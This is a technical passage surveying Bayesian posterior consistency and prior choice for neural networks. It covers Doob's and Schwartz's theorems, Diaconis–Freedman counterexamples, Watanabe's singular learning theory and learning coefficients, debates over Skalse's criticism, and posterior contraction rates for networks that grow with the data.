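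Joseph Doob proved the first general consistency theorem in 1949. In the version given in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), θ₀ is drawn from the prior, and independent observations are then drawn from the distribution with parameter θ₀. If different parameter values always give different distributions, the posterior is consistent with probability one. The proof uses the fact that an infinite sequence of observations determines its distribution, by the law of large numbers, and the distribution determines θ₀. The posterior mean of any bounded function of θ is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. It therefore converges, and its limit must be the function's true value.

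Doob's theorem is limited because its conclusion holds "with probability one" under the chosen prior. A prior that puts all its probability on a single value θ* satisfies the theorem but gives the wrong answer if the true value is anything else. Miller replies that this is a fault of the chosen prior. If there are finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the true values for which the theorem's conclusion fails have zero volume. But we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular θ₀ is one of these exceptions, and with infinitely many parameters the set of exceptions can be very large.

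Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition in 1965 that applies to a particular true distribution. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states it for independent observations from a distribution P₀. There must be tests that separate P₀ from everything outside a given neighbourhood of P₀, and for every δ > 0 the prior must give positive probability to the distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from P₀ is less than δ. The posterior probability of the neighbourhood then goes to one.

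Kullback–Leibler divergence is a natural measure of closeness here because it gives the rate at which a distribution loses likelihood relative to the truth. After n observations, a distribution within δ of the truth still has at least about e^(−nδ) times the likelihood of the truth. The tests ensure that distributions outside the neighbourhood lose likelihood at some faster exponential rate. If δ is small enough, the distributions close to the truth eventually dominate, however small their prior probability, provided it is not zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Kleijn describes a model in which the posterior is consistent although no prior satisfies the condition.

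### Models with infinitely many parameters

Describing a function generally takes infinitely many parameters, such as the coefficients of an infinite series of waves, and each coefficient can be given a prior. Castillo analyses a version in which each coefficient is observed with noise of variance 1/n and the k-th coefficient has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If that prior has variance 1/k³, its weight in the coefficient's posterior mean is k³/(k³ + n). At n = 1,000 this weight is 0.1% for the first coefficient, 50% for the tenth and 99.9% for the hundredth. At n = 1,000,000 it is 0.1% for the tenth and 50% for the hundredth. The prior's weight on any given coefficient shrinks towards zero as n grows, but at every n the prior still outweighs the data for infinitely many coefficients.

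The posterior in this example at least converges to the truth, but *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) surveys cases in which the posterior does not. According to the paper, the posterior of a smooth model with finitely many parameters converges to the truth exactly when every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. This condition is not sufficient when the unknown is a probability distribution over the positive integers. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. When the data come from that distribution, the posterior nevertheless converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

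A later construction of Freedman's, which Kleijn explains, is easier to follow. It puts half the prior probability on a single wrong distribution Q, under which every integer is possible, and spreads the other half over distributions that each rule out at least one integer. Some of these are extremely close to the truth in the ordinary sense, since removing the millionth integer from a distribution hardly changes it. But if the true process can produce every integer, each one eventually appears, and its first appearance eliminates all the distributions that ruled it out. With a suitable spread, the posterior probability of the second half tends to zero and that of Q tends to one. Schwartz's condition fails here because a distribution that rules out a possible outcome is at infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

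Freedman also proved that, in a topological sense, most combinations of truth and prior on this infinite die are inconsistent. Diaconis and Freedman report that people usually respond to such examples by saying nobody would ever use a prior like that, so they constructed a counterexample from a prior that a working Bayesian had proposed.

The task is to estimate a location θ from observations θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The prior on θ is a standard Gaussian. The prior on the error distribution is a symmetrised Dirichlet process, a standard prior over probability distributions, centred here on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Suppose the true location is 0 and the true error density has three peaks, one at zero and one on either side. For some densities of this kind, the posterior mean at large n is near a value γ about half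 the time and near −γ the other half, so it does not converge to 0. The sample mean and the median both do.

This happens because, for these densities, the posterior for θ behaves almost as if the errors were Cauchy. It concentrates where the average of log(1 + (x − θ)²) is lowest. If nearly all the observations lie close to −2 or 2, that average has a local maximum at 0 and its minima near ±√3 ≈ ±1.73. More data only sharpen the posterior's peaks near these two wrong values. But when the true error density has a single peak, the estimate is consistent.

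A regression example is closer to neural networks. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, consider an unknown function of infinitely many binary inputs, observed with Gaussian noise. They construct the prior by drawing a number k at random and then a function that depends on only the first k inputs. If the function's values have standard Gaussian priors, the posterior is consistent for every true function. If they have flat priors, which might seem more cautious, the posterior is usually inconsistent, and even unlimited data do not make up for the choice of prior.

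Diaconis and Freedman (1986) conclude that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". A real network has finitely many weights, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. Diaconis and Freedman expected similar trouble in large finite samples when there are many parameters, but they had not quantified it. In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) found that intuitive priors gave poor estimates in several models that had good, simple non-Bayesian estimators. Diaconis and Freedman suggest that this sensitivity to the prior can also be useful, because small changes to a prior's details can make the estimates much better.

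### The argument in five premises

The claim that enough data make the prior irrelevant can now be written out in full:

1. Unlimited data would determine every parameter, and the model is regular, with an invertible Fisher information matrix.
2. The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows.
3. The training inputs determine the function wherever the user will apply it.
4. Some setting of the parameters gives the true input-output relation, and the data are unbiased.
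5. The user computes the posterior accurately.

Therefore, if n is large enough, all priors with a continuous, positive density near the truth give nearly the same predictions, and these are nearly correct. A Gaussian weight prior meets this density condition, but each of the five premises is doubtful for neural networks.

The first premise is false for almost any network with a hidden layer, if only because swapping hidden units leaves its function unchanged. This symmetry alone does little harm. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the manual of the statistics package Stan, describes the same situation in mixture models, where swapping components produces several equivalent peaks but does not change predictions. Continuous symmetries are more serious. In the two-weight model f(x; w) = w₂w₁x with a true slope of 3, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 3 fits equally well, and however large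 n is, only the prior distinguishes between them. The Fisher information matrix is not invertible there, and *Metrological symmetries in singular quantum multi-parameter estimation* (2025), a paper on quantum measurement, points out that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply in such cases. The function can still be learned, since Schwartz's condition concerns distributions, not weights. But the posterior need not become Gaussian, and the speed of learning depends on the learning coefficient instead of the parameter count.

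As for the second premise, engineers tend to build larger networks when they have more data. In the extreme case, each new measurement has its own unknown mean. With σ = τ = 1, the prior then keeps a 50% weight in the estimate of every mean, however many measurements there are. *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains why the proof becomes harder in less extreme cases. The proof requires a region large enough to hold most of the posterior probability but small enough for the prior to be nearly constant on it, and such a region is harder to find when there are more parameters.

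The third premise matters because the theorems concern the kind of inputs that occur in the training data. In the sine-curve example, even unlimited data between −π and π would not determine the function outside that range unless the model tied the two regions together. Regression at inputs fixed in advance shows that this gap in the theory is real. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the analogue of Doob's theorem fails for observations that are independent but not identically distributed. In a related example, it restores the result by adding an assumption about where the inputs lie.

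The fourth premise is at best an approximation, because a network is unlikely to match reality exactly and real data sets contain mislabelled and unrepresentative examples. When the premise fails, the prior may fade just as quickly, but the posterior concentrates around the wrong answer, as with the instrument that read too high. *Variational bagging* (2025) adds that in a misspecified model the posterior can still become Gaussian, but generally with the wrong covariance, so its 95% regions need not contain even the best available parameter value 95% of the time.

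The fifth premise fails for any large network because every available posterior is an approximation. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) studies a design that needs less computation because only the output layer is Bayesian. Variational inference approximates that layer's posterior, and the rest of the network learns the layer's input features from the same data. The classical theorem assumes an exact posterior in a model specified beforehand, so it does not guarantee that this layer's uncertainty will shrink as 1/n. An approximate method may also end up in different regions of weight space under different priors, and its predictions can then depend on the prior even when the exact posterior's predictions would not.

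## Prior choice in singular models

The first premise, that the model is regular, fails for neural networks, which statisticians call singular models. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, describes Bayesian learning in such models as data accumulate. According to this theory, the influence of the usual weight priors still fades. But a prior whose density is zero at the weights that give the true function can slow learning by a constant factor, however much data arrives.

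### Why neural networks are singular

Consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x; a, b) = a tanh(bx). If the true function is zero, the network matches it whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the true weight settings form two lines that cross at the origin. Where a = 0, changing b does not affect the output, so the data carry no information about b and the Fisher matrix is not invertible. If the true function is instead 2 tanh(3x), only (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) match it, and the matrix is invertible at both.

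This pattern holds for all networks with one hidden layer of such units. Watanabe (2000), in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, notes that the Fisher matrix is singular exactly when a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, show that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is singular at every nontrivial weight vector.

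### Watanabe's expansion

Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the one that the weights w give, so that K(w) = 0 exactly at the true weight settings. Let F(n) be the average of −log p(D) over data sets of size n, where p(D) is the evidence. Watanabe proved that

F(n) = nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

Here S is the entropy of the true distribution, the average loss per observation for someone who already knows that distribution. λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and the number of weights d. O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. The theorem assumes that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution, that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series), and that the prior is confined to a bounded region,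 as a Gaussian cut off far from zero is.

To see where λ comes from, subtract nS. What remains is roughly

−log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) p(w) dw

Weights with K(w) well above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, so it is close to the prior probability that K(w) < 1/n. Write V(t) for the prior probability that K(w) < t. For small t,

V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1)

and setting t = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives the expansion. So λ measures how quickly the prior probability of nearly true weights shrinks as "nearly" becomes stricter.

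In a regular model, K grows with the squared distance from the single true setting. The region where K < t is then an ellipsoid with width proportional to √t and volume proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Flatter minima have smaller λ. For example, with one weight and K = w⁴, the region's width is proportional to t^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory, therefore interprets 2λ as an effective number of parameters, which is 1/2 in this example.

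The prediction error follows from the expansion. The posterior predictive probability of the next observation is the evidence for n + 1 observations divided by the evidence for n, so the average loss on that observation is F(n + 1) − F(n). Subtracting the unavoidable loss S leaves the generalisation error, the average divergence between the posterior predictive and the truth:

G(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n) − S ≈ λ[log(n + 1) − log n] ≈ λ/n

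The log log term contributes only −(m − 1)/(n log n). This step assumes that the O(1) term stops changing appreciably as n grows, but Murfet and colleagues cite a later proof by Watanabe that the average error is λ/n plus smaller terms.

The result applies to the full posterior average. For the MAP estimate, the error falls as C/n, and in singular models the constant C is generally larger than λ. Murfet and colleagues found that treating even the last layers of a network as Bayesian improved on MAP. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent.

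### How a prior can change the learning coefficient

Suppose that K(w) = w₁²w₂². Up to a constant factor, this is the divergence for the model f(x; w) = w₂w₁x when the true slope is zero. Watanabe finds λ from a zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z p(w) dw

which is finite for positive z. Extended to negative values, it first becomes infinite at z = −λ, and m is the order of that pole. With a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1,

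ζ(z) = (∫₀¹ u^(2z) du)² = 1/(2z + 1)²

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At n = 10,000, about 5.6% of the square satisfies K < 1/n. If K were w₁² + w₂², as in a regular model, the figure would be 0.008%.

Now let the prior density be proportional to |w₁w₂|^α on the same square, with α > −1 so that the total probability is finite. The calculation gives

ζ(z) = [(α + 1)/(2z + α + 1)]²

and therefore λ = (α + 1)/2. With α = 3 the density vanishes on both lines of true weights, and λ = 2. The posterior still converges to the truth, because the prior gives some probability to every region K < t, which is Schwartz's condition. But it needs about four times as much data as under the uniform prior to reach the same error, and this ratio stays the same as n grows. If α is negative, the density becomes infinite on the two lines and learning is faster: α = −1/2 gives λ = 1/4.

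These differences depend on the true slope being exactly zero. If it is 0.5, the true weights lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 0.5, where all these densities are finite and positive, and λ is 1/2 for every α.

Gaussian and Laplace priors have a finite positive density everywhere, so they give the same λ, whatever their width. The width affects only the O(1) term. In the zero-slope example, doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior raises F(n) by about log 4 ≈ 1.4 when n is large. Since F(n) − nS is the sum of the prediction errors over the first n observations, the wider prior adds about 1.4 to the total log loss, however long the sequence is. The prior's influence therefore fades as n grows, as in the classical case, even though the classical theorem does not cover this model.

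In singular models, the data can even shift posterior probability from the neighbourhood of one true weight setting to that of another. Suppose a model has a single weight and K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, so that w = −1 and w = 1 give exactly the same distribution. The posterior odds between those two points always equal the prior odds. But K is flatter around 1, so the posterior probability of the neighbourhood of 1 grows relative to that of −1 in proportion to n^(1/4). If the prior density is 100 times higher at −1 than at 1, the neighbourhood of 1 becomes more probable than that of −1 after somewhat more than a million observations.

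### Positive priors and Jeffreys' prior

A prior that vanishes at the truth would also slow learning in a regular model, but that would take bad luck or a strange prior. In neural networks, it can happen with Jeffreys' prior, a well-known default whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. Jeffreys' prior is attractive because it does not depend on how the model is parameterized. For example, describing the network by the logarithms of its weights gives the same distribution over functions. But the determinant is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is singular, which includes every weight setting whose function a smaller network could compute.

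Watanabe proved that when some weight setting gives the true distribution, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive throughout its region, and at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior. The upper bound holds because K is smooth and has its minimum at a true setting, so near that point K is at most a constant times the squared distance from it. The region K < t therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to √t, and that ball alone has prior probability proportional to t^(d/2).

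A single tanh unit, a tanh(bx), illustrates the lower bound. Near the origin, its Jeffreys' prior is roughly proportional to |a||b|³, and K is roughly proportional to a²b². The zeta function then has poles at z = −1, from a, and z = −2, from b. The pole nearer to zero gives λ = 1, which equals d/2 because the model has two parameters. A uniform prior gives λ = 1/2.

For larger networks, Watanabe gives a bound. Let a network have M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, and let the true function need only H₀ of those units. Each hidden unit has M incoming weights, one additive constant and N outgoing weights. Under a positive prior,

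λ ≤ ½[H₀(M + N + 1) + (H − H₀) min(M + 1, N)]

With 10 inputs, 1 output and 5 hidden units, the network has 5 × 12 = 60 weights. If the truth needs one hidden unit, the bound is ½[12 + 4 × 1] = 8. The necessary unit contributes 6, half its number of weights, as in a regular model. Each of the four spare units contributes only 1/2, because setting its single outgoing weight to zero switches it off, and its other 11 weights can then take any value. Watanabe proves that λ is exactly d/2 = 30 for these networks under Jeffreys' prior.

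At n = 10,000, the expected divergence is therefore at most about 0.0008 under a positive prior, and about 0.0030 under Jeffreys' prior. With Gaussian noise, these figures correspond to typical errors in the predicted function of 4% and 8% of the noise's standard deviation. Predictions converge to the truth under both priors, but reaching the same accuracy takes at least 3.75 times as much data under Jeffreys'. The gap widens with the number of spare units. With 50 hidden units, the bound on λ under a positive prior rises to 30.5, while λ under Jeffreys' prior rises to 300. But if the truth needs all five units of the original network, the bound is 30 and the positive prior has no guaranteed advantage.

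Jeffreys' prior is better for finding the right size of network. Networks can be compared by F(n), where lower is better. A spare hidden unit adds about ½ log n to F(n) under a positive prior and 6 log n under Jeffreys' prior, or 3.5 and 41 at n = 1,000, so Jeffreys' prior penalizes oversized networks much more heavily. Watanabe concludes that prediction and model selection need quite different priors. Jeffreys' prior does not exist for a ReLU network, because the determinant is zero everywhere.

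Watanabe also bounds the error when no weight setting gives the truth. If the error has a regular expansion in n, it is at most the smallest value of Gₖ + λₖ/n over all k, where Gₖ is the smallest divergence from the truth that the network can achieve with k hidden units, and λₖ is the bound above with k necessary units. In the 60-weight example, λₖ = (5 + 11k)/2, so each further unit adds 5.5/n and lowers the total only if it reduces the divergence by more than that. With little data, the posterior predictive is thus about as accurate as that of a small network, and it uses more units as n grows.

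### Whether a positive prior is a weak condition

Much of the literature treats the prior's positivity as a formality. Murfet and colleagues note that a prior non-zero at the true weights does not affect the exponent λ, and *DSLT 1* describes the choice of prior as irrelevant in the limit under reasonable conditions. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to Turing machines, gives the prior no significant role and allows a uniform one. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) assumes positivity.

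Other recent work calculates λ for particular models. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers deep linear networks and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) bounds λ near individual weight settings, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes it for models with two parameters. The definition of λ still includes the prior, as in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), but these calculations mainly concern the geometry of the model around the truth.

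Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Lucius Bushnaq disagreed about the condition in a LessWrong thread, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. Bushnaq began with the standard penalty for extra parameters. A model with k parameters of 32 bits each has 2^(32k) settings. If every setting gave a different function, a uniform prior would give each function a probability of 2^(−32k), which goes to zero as the model grows. He considers such a prior unreasonable, because a sensible one would favour simple functions and would not reduce their probability whenever someone adds parameters. In a singular model, many settings give the same function, so some functions keep a decent share of the probability. He wrote that "the two mistakes sort of cancel out". But the theory does not explain why the resulting prior over functions suits the world.

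Gietelink Oldenziel replied that λ does not depend on the prior "under very weak nonvanishing conditions", so the central insight was not about priors. Bushnaq denied that the conditions are weak. He argued that any prior that meets them would be a bad one if each weight setting gave a different function, and that such priors are not sensible just because people like to use them.

Gietelink Oldenziel later added a note that he had changed his mind, partly under Bushnaq's influence, and cited what he called Bushnaq's padding argument. Suppose every computer program is a string of L bits, but a certain function needs only the first ℓ. The remaining L − ℓ bits are padding and can take any value, so at least 2^(L−ℓ) strings compute this function, and a uniform prior over strings gives it a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ). The uniform prior therefore favours functions with short programs, much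 like the Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by 2^(−length). On this view, singular learning theory measures the same effect for continuous weights.

Gietelink Oldenziel's original statement is correct for every prior with a continuous, positive density, but this class excludes the priors that could change the learning rate, for better or worse. In the example K = w₁²w₂², suppose that a prior gives probability 1/2 to w₁ being exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly over the square. If the true slope is zero, the prior probability of the true function is at least 1/2, so V(t) never falls below 1/2 and the λ log n term disappears. The prediction errors then add up to at most log 2 ≈ 0.7 over any number of observations, whereas under the uniform prior their sum grows without limit, roughly as ½ log n. If the slope is not zero, the mixed prior's total loss is at most log 2 greater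 than the uniform prior's. In this small example, therefore, guessing that some weights are exactly zero can improve the rate if the guess is correct and adds little loss if it is wrong.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that small learning coefficients cannot explain why neural networks often generalise well from fewer examples than they have weights, although some introductions to the theory presented them as the explanation. A Bayesian network's inductive bias comes from its weight prior and the map from weights to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, including maps that generalise badly from small samples, so they cannot explain why neural networks generalise well. The theorems guarantee good predictions relative to the prior implicit in the model, which Skalse calls "a kind of Bayesian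 sleight of hand" unless we already believe that this prior suits real problems.

His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant 1 seems the simplest. Expressing the constant requires the last five parameters to multiply to 1. For x⁴, only θ₁ must equal 1, and the other products must be zero, which can happen in many ways. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient and that the model is biased towards complex functions.

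The calculation of λ needs a correction. Watanabe shows that when K is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the learning coefficients of the terms add. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five polynomial coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether the product of parameters that defines it must equal zero or one. So λ = 5/2 for all five functions. Their multiplicities differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the region of nearly correct weights is still larger for x⁴, by a factor that grows as (log n)⁴. A simpler model, f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂⁵, gives the difference in λ that Skalse wanted, with 0.6 for x⁴ and 1 for the constant. His objection therefore stands, because it is easy to build a singular model that favours the wrong functions.

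Daniel Murfet, the first author of *Deep Learning is Singular*, largely agreed in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He distinguished between how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all and why neural networks actually do so on natural data. In his view the theory comes close to explaining how it is possible, because λ can be far below d/2, but is far from explaining why neural networks have this advantage on the problems people care about. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet still thought that the theory made progress by reducing the second problem to smaller ones. The expected loss of a network drawn at random from the posterior is about

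L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is another constant, the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why these three numbers are small for neural networks on natural data.

Patrick Forré made a different objection, which another user relayed in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*. The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from weights to distributions, so the theory does not ignore the map. Skalse's polynomial behaves badly because λ and m depend on its unusual parameterisation. Forré is right about the definition, but this does not answer Skalse, because the formula λ/n holds whether λ is small or large. Someone still has to show that λ is small for networks on realistic problems.

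Another commenter sketched how to do this. If a narrow network generates the data, a wider one has spare units and hence a low λ, so wide networks learn such data easily. Watanabe's bound of 8 instead of 30 is an example. Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that the networks' inductive bias matches our own beliefs about the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Either way, the low λ follows from an assumption about what generates the data. The evidence that ordinary weight priors favour simple functions comes from other work, such as the experiments on Boolean functions.

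### Realistic sample sizes

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe real networks, even those trained by exact Bayesian inference. Networks have so many weights that the asymptotic formula can be far off for any practical n. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for it to be accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

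Even with two weights, the posterior can approach its large-data limit very slowly. For K = w₁²w₂² and a uniform prior, the posterior eventually concentrates at the origin, where the two lines of true weights cross. If we treat the posterior as uniform over the region K < 1/n, the share with both weights within 0.1 of zero is 18% at n = 10,000 and 55% at n = 100 million. It does not reach 90% until n is about 10³⁹. Skalse had raised a related problem with the loss min(|w₁|, |w₂|), which, like the losses of ReLU networks, is not analytic. For that loss, the share stays at about 10% for all large n.

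The O(1) term, which contains most of the prior's influence, can be large. In a regular model with 60 parameters, making an already wide Gaussian prior ten times wider adds about 60 log 10 ≈ 138 to F(n). At n = 1,000, the leading term λ log n is 30 × 6.9 ≈ 207. With a million parameters, the same change of prior adds about 2.3 million. The prior's contribution is bounded as n grows, but the bound increases with network size.

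Vaintrob's other main point is that the singularity has to be exact. Suppose the 60-weight network is learning a function made of one large hidden unit and four with tiny but non-zero effects. The truth then needs all five units, so in general the Fisher matrix is invertible there and λ is 30 under both a positive prior and Jeffreys'. But if each tiny unit reduces the divergence by only one part in a million, Watanabe's bound suggests that the unit is not worth using until n reaches about 5.5 million. Up to then, 8/n describes the error under a positive prior better than 30/n does. The positive prior's advantage over Jeffreys' is therefore large until n is in the millions, and eventually disappears. It is permanent only if a smaller network expresses the truth exactly, which is unlikely outside constructed examples.

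Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks the formula fails. One is a network that learns addition modulo a fixed number. A calculation that treats each neuron's weights as an independent draw from a common distribution predicts the Bayesian result, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term in this calculation does not come from the neighbourhood of any singularity, and it is not a rational number, whereas λ must be rational.

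The other case is the approximation of a trained weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, a technique engineers use to fine-tune large models. The singular formula applies if some of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In real networks, the i-th singular value falls off roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first, and no gap separates large values from negligible ones. Vaintrob reports that in this case the formula gets even the power law wrong.

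He concedes that worst-case estimates are often too pessimistic. In small models, the theory can be accurate with relatively little data. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to data from a single one. This model has three parameters, so d/2 = 1.5, but the true λ is 0.75. With 750 observations, their estimates averaged 0.758. A reply in Skalse's thread also reports that the expansion worked surprisingly well at fairly small n, but says that its validity for larger models is an open empirical question. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses Watanabe's methods to derive an explicit error bound for finite samples. Such a bound does not rely on the infinite-data limit, but it does not show that λ/n is close to the actual error of a large network.

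Vaintrob attributes the failures mainly to the assumption that the number of weights stays fixed while n goes to infinity. For a network with millions of weights, he expects the formula to become exact only at sample sizes nobody will ever reach.

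## Prior choice when the network grows with the data

Vaintrob objects to the second premise of the standard argument, that the number of parameters stays fixed as data accumulate. A network of fixed size can only approximate a general smooth function, and its approximation error remains however large n becomes. Theorists therefore study networks whose width and depth grow with n. There the prior can change the power of n at which the error falls, so the advantage of a good prior over a poor one can grow with the data instead of fading.

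### The best possible rate

Suppose the outputs are yᵢ = f₀(xᵢ) plus Gaussian noise, where f₀ is the ground-truth function and each xᵢ consists of d numbers. (From here on, d is the number of inputs, not weights.) The posterior contracts at rate εₙ if the total posterior probability of functions further than a constant multiple of εₙ from f₀ goes to zero. The distance between two functions is the root mean squared difference between their outputs.

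No prior can guarantee a faster rate than the minimax rate, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee for every function in a given class. The usual class contains functions of smoothness β. For β = 1 the function itself changes at a bounded rate, and for β = 2 its first derivatives do. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, give the minimax squared error for this class as

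εₙ² ≈ n^(−2β/(2β+d))

A rough calculation explains the formula. A model with N adjustable parameters can approximate a function of smoothness β with a squared error of about N^(−2β/d). Estimating the parameters from n noisy observations adds about N/n to the error. These two terms are equal when N = n^(d/(2β+d)), and both match the formula at that N. For β = 2 and d = 10, this N is about 720 at n = 10,000 and about 19,300 at n = 1,000,000.

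In this example the squared error falls as n^(−0.29), so reducing it tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data. But suppose that the truth has the form

f₀(x) = h(g₁(x₁) + … + g₁₀(x₁₀))

where h and every gᵢ are functions of one variable with smoothness 2. The minimax squared error then falls as n^(−0.8), and a tenfold reduction takes only 18 times as much data. For a composition like this, the rate depends on how many variables each component function takes, not on the total number of inputs. (The sum takes ten variables but is so smooth that it does not slow the rate.) If we ignore constants, a prior that exploits only the smoothness of this f₀ has a squared error about 110 times the optimum at n = 10,000, and about 1,200 times the optimum at n = 1,000,000.

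### Prior mass near the truth

To achieve a good rate, a prior must above all give enough probability to functions near the truth:

P(f is within εₙ of f₀) ≥ exp(−C n εₙ²)

for some constant C. The right-hand side comes from the likelihood. With unit noise variance, a function at distance ε from f₀ has a log-likelihood about nε²/2 lower than that of f₀. Functions several times further away than εₙ lose several times nεₙ², which is enough to outweigh a prior disadvantage of Cnεₙ². Schwartz's condition for consistency requires only that each fixed neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. Here the neighbourhood shrinks as n grows, and its probability must not shrink too fast.

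For β = 2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, nεₙ² is about 720. With C = 1, a prior probability of e^(−720), or about 10^(−313), is sufficient. With the one-dimensional structure, nεₙ² is only 6.3, so the prior must assign a probability of about 0.2% to a much smaller neighbourhood. A fast rate therefore requires a prior that favours the right kind of structure.

In *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, Polson and Ročková (2018) combine this condition with two others. Most of the prior probability must lie on a set of functions that is not too rich, because some wrong functions in a very rich set would fit the noise by chance. The prior probability outside this set must be even smaller than the prior probability near the true function.

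To prove results about weight priors, theorists usually find a network that approximates f₀ well, then calculate how much prior probability lies around its weights. The available approximation theorems have therefore determined which priors they could analyse.

### Spike-and-slab priors

Polson and Ročková relied on an approximation theorem in which most of the network's weights are zero. Their spike-and-slab prior sets each weight to either zero (the spike) or a value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 (the slab). For a given number of non-zero weights, all patterns of connections are equally likely.

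The result assumes ReLU activations, a fixed number d of inputs, a known bound on the size of the true function f₀, unit noise variance and a smoothness β below d. The network's depth grows as log n. If the user knows β and sets the width and the number of non-zero weights accordingly, the posterior contracts at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) times a power of log n, which is the minimax rate apart from the logarithmic factor.

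The smoothness β of the unknown function is rarely known, so their second theorem places priors on the width and the number of non-zero weights, giving larger networks lower probability. The posterior then reaches the same rate without requiring β as an input. The posterior probability that the network exceeds the optimal size, up to constants and logarithmic factors, also goes to zero.

This prior is hard to use because a sampler has to move between 2^T patterns of zeros, where T is the number of possible connections. Castillo and Egels describe spike-and-slab priors as a theoretical ideal, but one that can make sampling particularly computationally intensive.

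### Gaussian weights

For several years, no comparable theorem covered independent Gaussian weights, although most users chose them. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, trace the gap to the approximation theorems. These required either many zero weights, to which a Gaussian gives no probability, or weights whose size grew without limit as the approximation improved. At a weight of 100, the log density of a standard Gaussian is 5,000 below its peak, while that of a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, is only 9 below. If many weights had to be that large, a Gaussian prior would put far too little probability near the truth.

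Kong and Kim constructed a fully connected network whose weights all stay below a fixed bound however accurate the approximation becomes. Their theorem covers functions of any smoothness β > 0 and networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero). They use the theorem to derive near-minimax posterior contraction for a class of priors that includes independent Gaussians.

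A Gaussian weight prior can be nearly optimal for smooth functions, but only if the network is the right size. According to Castillo and Egels, the ideal width in this kind of construction is proportional to n^(d/(4β+2d)). With ten inputs and a million observations, and ignoring the constant, that is about 140 units per layer for β = 2 and about 320 for β = 1. Kong and Kim must put a prior on the width and sample it along with the weights to reach the optimal rate without knowing β.

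### Heavy-tailed weights

Castillo and Egels avoid sampling the width by making the network deliberately too large. Each hidden layer has about √n units, which is at least the ideal width for every β and d, and the depth is slightly more than log n. Each weight is a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a Cauchy or a Student distribution, multiplied by a very small scale:
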